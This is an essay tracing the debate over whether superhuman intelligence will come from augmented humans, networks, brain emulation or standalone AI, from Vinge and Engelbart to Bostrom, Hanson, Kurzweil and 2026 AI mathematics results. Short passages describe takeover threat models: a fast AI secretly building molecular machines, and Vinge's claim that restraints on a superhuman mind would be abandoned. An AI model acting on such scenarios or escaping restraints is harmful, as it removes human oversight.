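# Will superhuman intelligence come from amplified humans and networks, or from standalone AI?

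## Vinge's four routes and the older choice between augmenting people and replacing them

Superhuman intelligence, or superintelligence, means an intellect of any kind that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. People who expect one to appear disagree about what form it will take. Some expect a standalone AI, a machine that thinks without a human as a working part. Others expect it to come from people, either through genetics, drugs or implants that improve the brain itself (enhancement), or through collectives of people and machines whose joint output no member could match. The dispute mixes two questions that may have different answers: which route will produce superintelligence first, and which is safer.

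Most later discussion starts from a list by Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), who taught mathematics and computer science and wrote science fiction. In March 1993 he gave a paper at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, named four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

1. Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
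2. Large computer networks "wake up" together with their users.
3. Interfaces between person and computer become so intimate that the user counts as superhuman.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge called the event the Singularity, a point past which old models of the world stop working. He took the idea of runaway improvement from the British statistician I. J. Good, whose 1965 argument he quotes. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beats every human at intellectual work will also design better machines, which will design still better ones. The first three routes depend on computer hardware, and Vinge got his date by extrapolating the trend in hardware progress. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising success in thirty years for thirty years, so Vinge committed to a range, saying he would be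 surprised if the Singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030.

The extrapolation needed an estimate of how much computing a brain does, and researchers disagreed about it. Vinge describes a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992. Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest machines of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assumed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If this second group was right, Vinge thought, there might never be a Singularity. Instead, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work.

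Vinge's essay distinguishes weak from strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is human-like but runs faster. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked at home by masters who think a million times more slowly; over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely find a way out. Strong superhumanity requires a better kind of mind, which speed alone does not produce. He suggests that a dog's mind run very fast for a thousand years would still yield no human insight. A whole-brain emulation (a computer simulation of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would) becomes weakly superhuman once it is sped up enough. Vinge admits that the strong kind is harder to picture, but he expects such minds to communicate much faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. Software could do these things fairly naturally, while a person would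 need a very good interface, so the distinction already favors software over augmented people.

### The easier road that was not clearly safer

Vinge grouped networks and interfaces under the name intelligence amplification (IA), and thought it very likely "a much easier road" to superhumanity than pure AI. He argued that the hardest development problems are already solved in humans, so building on what people are should be easier than first working out what they are and then making a machine to match. He offered two precedents from biology, which he called conjectural: Graham Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals, and Lynn Margulis's case that mutualism drives evolution. As an example from his own day, he said that a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test.

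Starting from the human brain may give augmentation a head start, but it could still take longer to reach superhuman intelligence. Vinge's remarks on brain-computer interfaces (devices that read signals from the brain or write them to it without using muscles or senses) suggest that, for interfaces, building on an already formed brain is also an obstacle. He thought low-rate links feasible, and noted that even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who otherwise had to work through menus. Tapping the optic nerve might yield about a megabit per second, but only with detailed knowledge of the visual system and very precise placement of electrodes. Adding a fast channel to the brain's existing paths would be "vastly more intractable". To get around this, he suggested having the electrodes in place while the brain was forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos, though he expected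 no success in the first years.

His other projects relied less on biology. One was to let human-computer teams into chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost every human player, and Vinge wondered how much work had gone into using that power to help a human play even better. Such contests began in 1998, and for some years the best teams beat the machines. Another project was groupware designed as if the group were a single organism, with something like a "Rules of Order" that would separate members' expertise from their egos. He thought the Internet was progressing faster than anything else on his list and that people vastly underestimated it.

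Vinge had hoped that amplification would also be the safer choice, since it lets humans take part in what comes next, but he reports losing that hope. He writes that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". He adds that millions of years of evolution have led humans to treat competition as deadly, and that a creature built from scratch might be more benign than one descended from "fang and talon", though he gives no reason to expect a designed mind to turn out well. Earlier in the essay he argues that any rules strict enough to restrain such a mind would also make it less able, so competitors would favour the unrestrained version. In 1993, then, he thought amplification was probably easier but neither route was clearly safe.

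By 2005 he had a different argument for amplification, based on the pace of change. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005) distinguishes a soft takeoff, which takes years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. Vinge found reasons for hope in the soft takeoff and hardly any in the hard one. He thought amplification might let researchers keep up as events speed up, and with the Internet it could put very large numbers of thoughtful people to work on the problem. He did not claim that this would slow anything down. He also kept the old objection, now credited to his friend Mike Gannis, and proposed two partial remedies. One was to encourage public research, since nobody can ban secret military research, and the other was to spread the benefits as widely as possible.

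The same talk describes how the whole forecast could fail. The best achievable effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of the hardware's speed, bandwidth and memory. Each doubling of the hardware would then add the same amount of effectiveness, so exponential progress in chips would give only linear progress in what they can do. The signs would be large software projects failing and demand for hardware falling behind supply.

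Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept AI, amplification, and networks plus humanity on the list, and added "Digital Gaia", in which sensors, motors and logic become so small and widespread that the environment itself is the computing system. He no longer listed biology separately, remarking that biological life has virtues but, in this context, "doesn't have legs". He also noted that the human side of any network stops at a few billion people, while the machine side has far more room to grow, which matters to anyone who expects collectives to stay human in any important sense. He stood by the window of 2005 to 2030. He now described the routes as "concurrent and interacting", which makes it harder to ask which comes first, because an advance on one route can contribute to another.

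### Engelbart, Licklider and the AI laboratories

Amplification had been a research programme for thirty years when Vinge presented it alongside AI. The phrase is older still. The reading list *Intelligence augmentation* (1994) includes the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's 1956 paper "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", from a volume co-edited by John McCarthy, a founder of AI research.

The programme's founding document is *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report that Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), wrote for the US Air Force. Engelbart started from the claim that intelligence probably does not limit what a person can achieve today. People solve hard problems by breaking them into manageable steps, and their culture supplies the means to do this. He sorted those means into four classes: artifacts (physical tools, including computers),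 language (the concepts and symbols a person thinks with), methodology (procedures and strategies), and the training that makes the other three usable. He wanted to improve the whole system of trained person, tools, language and methods. A better tool does little until people change how they work, and one improvement can set off a chain of others.

He gave the example of an architect working at a three-foot screen with a computer "clerk." The architect does the designing, while the clerk draws the hillside, moves walls on request, and traces the future occupants' daily movements to find where doors will clash and halls will get crowded.

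Engelbart's strategy, which he called bootstrapping, was to take the quickest gains first and use the extra effectiveness to pursue the next ones. He wanted to begin with computer programming because better-equipped programmers would build better equipment. In an interview for the Stanford Oral History Project's *Douglas Engelbart* (1987), he described the cycle as building something, using it, improving it and then building a different one. The first such tool was a text system for the group's own reports and software. At first he could hardly work this way, because his initial money from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) obliged him to run his programs on a shared machine in Santa Monica that was available for only a couple of hours a day and kept crashing.

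That money came from J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had published his own case for partnership two years before Engelbart's report. In the Smithsonian's *Interview with Douglas Engelbart* (1994), Engelbart said that Licklider had felt obliged to pay, out of embarrassment, because the two were saying the same kind of thing. Unlike Engelbart, Licklider expected the partnership to end. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", but expected "a fairly long interim" first, in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines alone would not do much militarily significant thinking until 1980. Licklider calculated that this left about five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

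Licklider's evidence that the partnership would be worthwhile was a log of his own working hours in 1957. He had spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think: finding data, converting units, plotting graphs. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate. From the log he drew a division of labour in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and do the judging, "at least in the early years", while machines did the routine work between decisions. North had written of "mechanically extended man". Licklider reversed the phrase, suggesting that systems in which people do mainly what nobody has managed to automate were "humanly extended machines", and he refused to count them as symbiosis. In *Licklider 1960*, Andrej Karpathy (2023), an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, reads the paper as saying that augmentation may be a temporary stage on the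 way to full automation, though one long enough to deserve thought.

Across town from Engelbart, John McCarthy aimed to leave the person out. The Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007) records that he coined the term "artificial intelligence" in his 1955 proposal for a conference at Dartmouth College. Marvin Minsky co-wrote the proposal. The history *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* (2012) defines their field as the attempt to get computers to do things that would count as intelligent if a person did them. In the 1960s McCarthy helped set up an AI laboratory at Stanford while Engelbart ran his Augmentation Research Center at SRI, each about a mile from the university. In Robohub's interview *Turning the lens on robotics reporting* (2016), the reporter John Markoff says that McCarthy thought a working artificial intelligence was possible within a decade, and that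 the two laboratories gave rise to communities that "don't really speak to each other".

Minsky's public forecasts went further. Darrach (1970), a magazine article, quotes him as predicting a machine that would reach genius level within months of its first success and have "incalculable" powers a few months later. Colleagues told the reporter that fifteen years was more realistic. Minsky later said the article had misquoted him, so it is better evidence of the mood around the field than of his considered view.

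Engelbart told the Stanford Oral History Project that he had tried to interest Allen Newell in augmentation. Newell, with Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, had written some of the first reasoning programs. As Engelbart remembered it, the group answered that if machines were going to be so smart, there was no point in building something special for people. That answer assumes that Licklider's interim, when people and computers would work together, would last almost no time. The split can be exaggerated, though, since ARPA paid for both kinds of work, and Markoff himself thought in 2016 that about half of AI researchers wanted to use their methods to keep humans in the loop.

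### Hanson's test case

Engelbart's plan resembles Good's runaway, except that a team of people takes the machine's place in the loop. In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson used the plan to test whether such loops run away. His posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the book edition of his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Hanson first says that tool A "aids" tool B if people use A when improving B. If these relations form a short cycle and the aid is strong, a set of tools can improve together quickly. He then imagines a firm, UberTool, that keeps its improvements to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries.

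Hanson argued that Engelbart came closer to this than anyone. Engelbart saw early that computers were the tools most open to mutual improvement, knew in detail what those tools would look like, and led a skilled team that in 1968 first showed the public the mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext. But Hanson (2008) writes in *Friendly Teams* that the team "didn't come remotely close to displacing much of anything" and did not even become radically productive at improving its own tools. His explanation is that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He then asks why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to do what Engelbart's team could not.

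This is only one case, and a messy one. Hanson says that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Engelbart told the Smithsonian that the research was shut down in 1976, when he lost his laboratory and SRI sold the system. Some of his people had left for Xerox's new research centre around 1971, and many more followed at the end. SRI had distrusted him from the start and would not let him manage his own first project. A critic could say that these troubles kept the loop from ever running fully. But the departures also support Hanson, since the ideas had their effect by spreading beyond the team that had them. The case is evidence against a small group using better tools to pull away from everyone else. It is much weaker evidence about amplification across a whole society, which Engelbart wanted and to a fair degree got. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's output did not feed back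 strongly enough into what produced it, which he sees as the difference between a human team and an AI that can rewrite itself.

### The camps

The two sides had been arguing in the same forums for years before that exchange. Many of them had met through the Extropians, a movement that formed around the magazine *Extropy*, which the philosopher Max More co-founded in 1988. Extropians treated human limits as engineering problems. Their principles included "self-transformation", and they discussed drugs, implants, life extension and uploading the mind to a computer as ways to change themselves. They usually imagined a superhuman being as their own future self. Yudkowsky and Hanson both took part in the movement's mailing list, so AI-first views developed in a community that had originally favoured enhancement.

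Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who tried to build artificial brains in hardware, expected a political conflict among three groups. In his 2005 book *The Artilect War*, Cosmists want to build "artilects", godlike machine intellects, and regard doing so as humanity's purpose. Terrans want to forbid it because such machines might wipe people out. Cyborgists want to become artilects themselves by adding machinery to their own brains. De Garis doubted that Cyborgists could remain a separate group for long, because the machine part of a cyborg would soon outweigh the human part so heavily that Terrans would see no difference between a cyborg and an artilect. He thought the conflict could end in a war that killed billions. That forecast is speculation, but his point about cyborgs doesn't depend on it and is a real problem for anyone who prefers enhancement because it keeps humans in charge.

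The Singularity Summits gave all these people a shared stage. The Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI), the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel founded the conference in 2006, and MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists the talks up to 2012. Sorted by title, they show which routes had advocates or at least experts willing to speak:

| Route | Some of the speakers |
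|---|---|
| Standalone AI | Ben Goertzel on reaching a positive Singularity in nine years (2007) and on his OpenCog project (2008); Sam Adams (2007); Itamar Arel (2009); Demis Hassabis on neuroscience and machine learning as a way to general AI (2010); Yudkowsky (2007, 2011) |
| Enhancement and interfaces | William Dickens on cognitive ability (2009); Ed Boyden on engineering the brain with light (2009); Brian Litt on brain-machine interfaces (2010); Steve Mann on intelligence augmentation (2010) |
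| Whole-brain emulation | Dharmendra Modha of IBM (2008); Anders Sandberg and Randal Koene (2009); Hanson (2012) |
| Networks and collectives | Nova Spivack on the "global brain" (2008); Michael Nielsen on collaborative networks in science (2009); Alexander Wissner-Gross on planetary-scale intelligence (2011) |

AI dominated the 2007 programme, talks on the brain were concentrated in 2009 and 2010, and there were never more than a few talks on networks. The host institute was devoted to making AI friendly, so the roster reflects its choice of speakers as much as wider opinion. Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke in 2010, the year they co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Vinge appeared in 2008 and 2012.

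*Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey 2007), a report from the 2007 meeting, describes how Yudkowsky divided ideas of the "Singularity" into three schools. The Event Horizon school follows Vinge and holds that nobody can foresee a world run by minds greater than ours. The Accelerationist school, best known through Kurzweil, holds that information technology improves exponentially and will bring the Singularity before 2050. The Intelligence Explosion school follows Good and argues from a feedback loop in which intelligence improves intelligence. Yudkowsky said that the three schools support one another but that none requires or implies another.

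These schools disagree more about pace and predictability than about what the superhuman mind is made of, so they don't correspond neatly to Vinge's routes. In practice, two of them lean towards particular routes. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, and Good's loop runs most simply in a machine that can redesign itself. The Event Horizon school favours no route, because a strongly amplified human would be as opaque to the rest of us as any AI.

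## The case for building an artificial mind from scratch

Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted Good's feedback argument and asked what sort of mind could run the loop. In his papers for the Singularity Institute around 2001, he proposed a computer program. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) describes how to get from the world of that year to a smarter-than-human intelligence through "seed AI", an AI that keeps improving itself until it can decide what to do next. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky hoped to use the AI's design to solve the separate problem of whether it would treat people well.

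### What a program can do to itself

Yudkowsky first conceded that the brain has about 10^14 synapses working in parallel, that evolution has probably refined its design more than a team of programmers could, and that it already works. His argument was about what would change once somebody had a working AI, even a mediocre one.

A program can read and alter its own code, but people cannot inspect their own neurons by introspection. Human programmers also have no natural sense for code. Yudkowsky compared them to a painter without a visual cortex, and proposed giving an AI a built-in perception of code like the one people have for shapes. Such an AI might surpass people at programming well before it matched their general intelligence.

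An AI can also take on more hardware. Yudkowsky used an estimate that prefrontal capacity grew about sixfold in the five million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, it grows sixfold in 3.9 years. The extra hardware could go into one larger mind instead of many separate ones. Six people will usually outdo one person, but by far less than one person outdoes six chimpanzees. Yudkowsky suspected that people value teamwork partly because they can't build one big human.

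An artificial mind could also think much faster than a human. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and chips perform billions of steps in that time. Yudkowsky thought known physics would allow a mind to run a million times faster than a brain, completing a year of thought in about 31 seconds. In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) imagined such a mind working out how proteins fold, ordering custom molecules from laboratories and using them to start building molecular machines. The whole process takes about a week, which the mind would experience as some 19,000 years.

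Most of that week is spent on laboratory work and deliveries, which faster thinking does not shorten. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of protein structures in 2020, and no molecular machines followed. That is only weak evidence against the story, because AlphaFold is a narrow predictor and the story involves a general mind. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a companion page to the book that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2025, still lists speed among the main advantages, along with copies that exchange experiences. In the book, they allow a thousand transistor operations for each neural spike and estimate a ten-thousand-fold speed-up. Such figures compare single components, and a whole mind would run that fast only with enough chips to match what billions of neurons do at once.

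Yudkowsky gave most weight to an AI's ability to improve its own design. Evolution improved the hominid brain, and brains of roughly constant power then accumulated culture, but in both cases the improver stayed much the same. A seed AI that improves its design also becomes a better designer. This is why Yudkowsky said his kind of Singularity had little to do with Moore's Law, whereas Vinge had taken his dates from the hardware trend. Yudkowsky did not think runaway improvement would follow automatically. Each improvement has to enable the AI to find enough new ones to reach the next stage, and early on the programmers would do nearly all the work. He called self-improvement a consequence of seed AI, "not a cheap way to achieve AI".

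AI has since developed in a way that fits only part of this case. Engineers build the strongest systems by training large neural networks, and nobody can read the billions of numbers inside one as a programmer reads code. These systems can still be easily copied, sped up and given more hardware, but so far they do not improve themselves by editing their own source code. Instead, a model can help to improve its successor by writing software and running experiments, much as a human engineer would. In 2006 Yudkowsky described a similar way of building AI, in which developers pile up algorithms that work without any deep understanding of why, and presented it as a path to catastrophe.

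### Why he expected AI before uploads

In the same chapter, published as Yudkowsky (2008), Yudkowsky tests the preference for augmentation with an extreme case: before anyone builds an AI, scientists scan a person into a computer neuron by neuron and slowly upgrade the copy until it is superintelligent. He asks whether this is possible before asking whether it is desirable, so that people don't become attached to an impossible option.

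He argues that a faithful simulation must reproduce every accident of biology that affects thought, so it needs far more computing power than the brain has. Enough hardware for a brain-equivalent AI will therefore exist some time before anyone can run an upload. Knowledge of how to write such an AI will probably have grown too, because the technology for scanning a whole brain in that much detail will already have given researchers years of excellent images of neural circuits at work.

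A plain copy is also only as clever as the original. To make it cleverer, someone has to understand how the brain's high-level functions produce intelligence, and Yudkowsky thought a person who understood that could more easily build an AI. The upgrade would also be dangerous, because brains did not evolve to be modified. A change in the balance of neurotransmitters can trigger schizophrenia, and larger changes might well drive the copy mad. He compared the plan to scaling up a bird to the size of a 747, which is even harder than building the airliner because it requires the same aerodynamics and a good deal more.

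The argument is weakest where it moves from hardware to AI. Having enough computing power doesn't help people who don't know what program to run, and copying a brain is attractive because it might produce a mind without anyone having to understand how it works. Upgrading an upload may also be unnecessary, since one that simply runs fast is already weakly superhuman by Vinge's definition. Yudkowsky thought scanning would most probably need molecular nanotechnology, though he allowed in a footnote that electron microscopes might be enough. Researchers have since used electron microscope images to map a fruit fly's entire brain.

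Yudkowsky wrote that he had no strong confidence that friendly AI was easier or safer than human augmentation, and that he might switch jobs if someone found a technique that was easier, safer and powerful enough to matter. But he objected to waiting for one, because if AI turned out to be easier, people who had waited for enhanced humans would have nothing ready when it arrived. Working on friendly AI in the meantime would do no harm, even if enhancement proved easier. He expected biology to be slow, because regulators would block experiments on people and because even geniuses need years to learn their trade. Much later he came to support human enhancement on grounds of safety.

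### Goertzel's intelligent internet

Ben Goertzel thought he could both build an AI and make the network itself intelligent. The Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ben Goertzel* (2020) introduces him as the designer of the OpenCog AI framework, the founder of SingularityNET and a former director of research at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. In the late 1990s he ran Webmind, a company that tried to build a general AI spread across many networked machines. It closed in 2001.

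Goertzel described the "global brain" as developing in three phases. In the first, which had already begun, computers and networks help people to think and communicate with each other. In the second, the internet itself becomes intelligent, partly through self-organisation and partly through engineering. The third is a full Singularity. He relied on a purpose-built general AI to bring about the second phase, rather than on more traffic and more links. The AI would run on the network and supply the reasoning, while the network supplied knowledge and contact with people. His plan therefore combined the first two routes on Vinge's list.

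Goertzel's nine-year forecast at the 2007 Summit, which assumed people would really try, ran to 2016. OpenCog had not produced a general AI by then, and that year's most famous advance, a victory over one of the world's best Go players, came from DeepMind. Goertzel could fairly answer that nobody had funded his project on the scale he asked for. But a forecast that depends on enough effort is hard to prove wrong, because its author can always say the effort fell short.

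In early 2024 he was still giving dates, and thought human-level AI plausible between 2027 and 2032. He has also kept to his design. The current version, OpenCog Hyperon, combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolutionary learning, and he regards large language models as useful components that will not reach general intelligence alone. SingularityNET, where separately owned AI services can trade with one another, continues the global-brain half of the plan. In his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he argued that an AI's values would depend on how people build and use it, and that open, decentralised development was safer. His dates may yet prove about right, but the progress that makes them look reasonable came mostly from companies that trained very large neural networks, rather than from either of his projects.

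### Bostrom's five paths

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. He based this forecast on estimates of the brain's processing power, the trend in computer hardware, and the time neuroscientists would need to learn enough for engineers to imitate the brain's methods. His definition of superintelligence allowed for a mind made of any material, even cultured brain tissue. It excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they do worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

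In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom compared five paths to superintelligence and thought AI was the most likely to reach it first. He argued that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do the same. He warned that this argument does not show when they will succeed. Repeating evolution's search might take vastly more computing power than anyone will soon have, and intelligent observers will always find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, however unlikely that was.

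Emulation came next. It needs much better versions of existing tools but no theory of intelligence, so outsiders could follow its progress. Bostrom did not expect it within about fifteen years. Even if it went quickly, he thought AI would probably still arrive first, because engineers could use partial knowledge of the brain to build brain-inspired AI before anyone had a complete copy. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the pictures of the brain that would come before an upload.

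The three remaining paths keep biological humans in the system. Bostrom thought biological enhancement could produce people more capable than anyone alive, but each generation takes about twenty years to grow up, and the brain's limits are well below what machines could reach. He thought better networks and organisations might eventually amount to a weak collective superintelligence, but were more likely to mainly speed up work on the other paths. He rated brain-computer interfaces the least promising. The surgery carries risks, and the eyes already deliver around ten million bits a second, so a faster channel would not help the brain with the slower task of making sense of the information.

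Bostrom compared the paths by how soon each could produce results and how far each could raise intelligence. Enhancement ranks lower mainly because its potential is more limited. Someone who wants only moderately smarter people, perhaps to make AI safer, could accept his whole analysis and still prioritize enhancement.

### Hanson's case that copies come first

Robin Hanson agreed that machines would overtake people, but he expected the machines to be copies of people. His 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, describes an economy run by emulated workers, or "ems". He guessed that ems would arrive within roughly a century, but said the date mattered less than whether they came before ordinary AI reached human level. He defined ordinary AI as algorithms that people write, including statistical ones, and estimated that at past rates of progress it would take centuries to reach that level.

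He got that rate by asking researchers with long experience how far their own subfields had moved towards human-level ability in twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way, with no sign of acceleration. At that pace, reaching human-level ability would take 200 to 400 years. The method's strength is that it relies on what specialists have seen for themselves. It fails if a single technique starts to improve many subfields at once, as training large networks has done since about 2012.

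In *The Age of Em*, Hanson explains that an emulation needs a computer fast enough to run it, a scan of a particular brain that shows which types of cell are where and what each connects to, and a model of how each type of cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals on.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* finds that the bottleneck in brain emulation is now experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain would take about 10^18 operations a second if simplified neurons are good enough, and about 10^22 if the simulation must model each cell's electrical behaviour in detail. Supercomputers passed the lower figure in 2022.

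Researchers have scanned the brain of a fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. A mouse has 500 times as many, and a human about a million times as many. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* recounts an earlier estimate that mapping a mouse brain would take up to seventeen years, including about five years of imaging with twenty electron microscopes, and produce 500 petabytes of images. If data grows in proportion to neurons, a human brain would fill about a million petabytes. The mouse images would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to check the computer's tracing of the connections would add $7–21 billion. The article's writer once thought brain emulation absurd, but changed his mind after a year of research because recent breakthroughs had opened a path to complete maps.

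Checking makes up more than nine-tenths of that estimate, so the obvious way to make emulation affordable is to have AI do the checking. Progress in AI therefore brings emulation closer, but the AI would come first, which counts against Hanson's forecast.

Cell models are further behind. A wiring diagram does not show how strongly each connection acts or how a cell's behaviour changes with experience. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons, in 1986, and nobody has yet turned it into a convincing emulation of the worm. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the fly's whole brain using very simple model neurons and correctly predicted which cells take part in feeding and grooming, though their simulation is far from a copy of one particular fly. Better models need recordings of living brains, and no one has recorded any animal's entire brain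 at the resolution of single neurons. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that faithful emulation of brains with under a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, could come within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. By its count, fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation.

Despite the progress of language models, Hanson still doubted that human-level AI was close in a 2024 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira. Others regard the race as over. In *Lena, or the road not taken*, Belkin observes that a sensible futurist twenty-five years earlier would have bet against both technologies, and that machine learning has since produced digital intelligence while brain measurement has not. Hanson can reply that today's systems still cannot do everything a human worker does, but his forecast also depended on ordinary AI progressing slowly, which it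 has not done.

### A test from complexity theory

All these forecasts depend on whether engineers can produce intelligence without copying a human or making one part of the system. The best evidence so far comes from mathematics, where a result is either right or wrong and the record often shows who contributed what.

One of the clearest cases concerns 3-SAT, a basic problem in computer science. The input is a list of conditions on *n* true-or-false variables. Each condition involves three variables and requires, for instance, that the first be true or the second false or the third true. The task is to determine whether any assignment meets all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes 2^n steps, so each extra variable doubles the work. Better methods had reduced the base of that exponential, but according to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method would still take exponential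 time in the worst case. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) is a short account of how the hypothesis was disproved.

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it. The notation means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*, the number of variables. If the exponent were the square root of *n*, for example, 10,000 variables would take 2^100 steps instead of 2^10,000. That is still enormous, and the result does not make 3-SAT easy in practice or settle whether P equals NP. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments, which is harder than finding out whether one exists. An internal research version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. It wrote 14 million tokens in the process, roughly a hundred books' worth. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.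 The proof also exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An internal OpenAI model independently reached a similar result at about the same time.

The division of labour matters more to the question of amplified humans or standalone AI than the theorem does. Licklider expected people to form the hypotheses and machines to do the routine work, but here the idea came from the machine and people helped to explain it afterwards.

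Other results from 2026 show how much the human contribution can vary. In August, Anthropic reported a new lower bound concerning the Riemann zeta function. A staff member who was not a mathematician had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas failed. He told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work. He mostly offered encouragement, but without it Claude might have stopped after the first failure. Anthropic also had a team of agents translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, which took them under two weeks and about six billion tokens. This was an impressive amount of work, but the agents closely followed Andrew Wiles's existing proof.

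Successes can also make a method look more reliable than it is. On 1 August, Willison (2026) described OpenAI's solutions, each costing less than $2,000, to ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. He pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without solving them. A high failure rate would raise the average cost per solution, though the ten solutions would still be new mathematics.

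These results show that engineers can build, without scanning a brain, systems that do original work at the frontier of a difficult field with no human taking part in the reasoning. Whether a system that learned from human writing counts as made "from scratch" is disputed. Superintelligence also requires superiority in nearly every field, and mathematics suits machines unusually well because a computer can check a proof immediately. A new drug or institution has to be tested in the world, which is slow, like the courier deliveries Yudkowsky describes.

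## The case for enhancing the human brain

Ray Kurzweil expects machines to reach human-level intelligence on their own and people to keep up by merging with them. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he forecast that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. Tiny robots would enter the brain through its capillaries and exchange signals with the neurons. Kurzweil argued that the biological part of a mind has a roughly fixed capacity, while the machine part would at least double in power every year and so would soon do most of a person's thinking. He put the Singularity at 2045, when the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

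He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). During the 2030s, he wrote, the robots would connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. Those computers would act as extra layers of the brain, multiplying its intelligence millions of times by 2045. In an October 2025 lecture at MIT, he still predicted that computing would blend completely with human thinking.

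Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI seemed extravagant in 2005 and no longer does. His prediction that people will merge with AI is weaker, because it depends on robots that nobody has built. He also expects human-level AI some years before the merger, so he agrees with those who think standalone AI will come first.

### Musk's bandwidth argument

Elon Musk wants to make the connection with electrodes. He founded Neuralink in 2016, and on 28 January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in an accident, became the first person to receive its implant. Vance describes in *The Merge* how a surgeon removed a circle of skull so that a robot could sew threads carrying electrodes into Arbaugh's motor cortex, the region that controls movement. Software translates the signals from the electrodes into cursor movements.

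Musk also has plans for healthy people. In September 2026 he told Chinese state television that people communicate at no more than about 100 bits per second, while computers exchange trillions. According to 每日经济新闻's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, he said that even an AI that wanted to serve people would find talking to them like talking to a tree. He added that any technology that speeds up human communication will better align people and machines.

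In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from 2024, Musk said that much of the brain's work is compressing concepts into a few syllables, which the listener then has to unpack, and that a lot gets lost on the way. He admitted that the compression may be useful, since it forces people to pick out what matters. He expected implants to reach 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps a megabit within five years.

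Progress so far has been much slower than that. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink had worked with more than 30 participants by November 2026. The US Food and Drug Administration had just allowed it to start a pivotal trial, whose results can support an application to sell a device.

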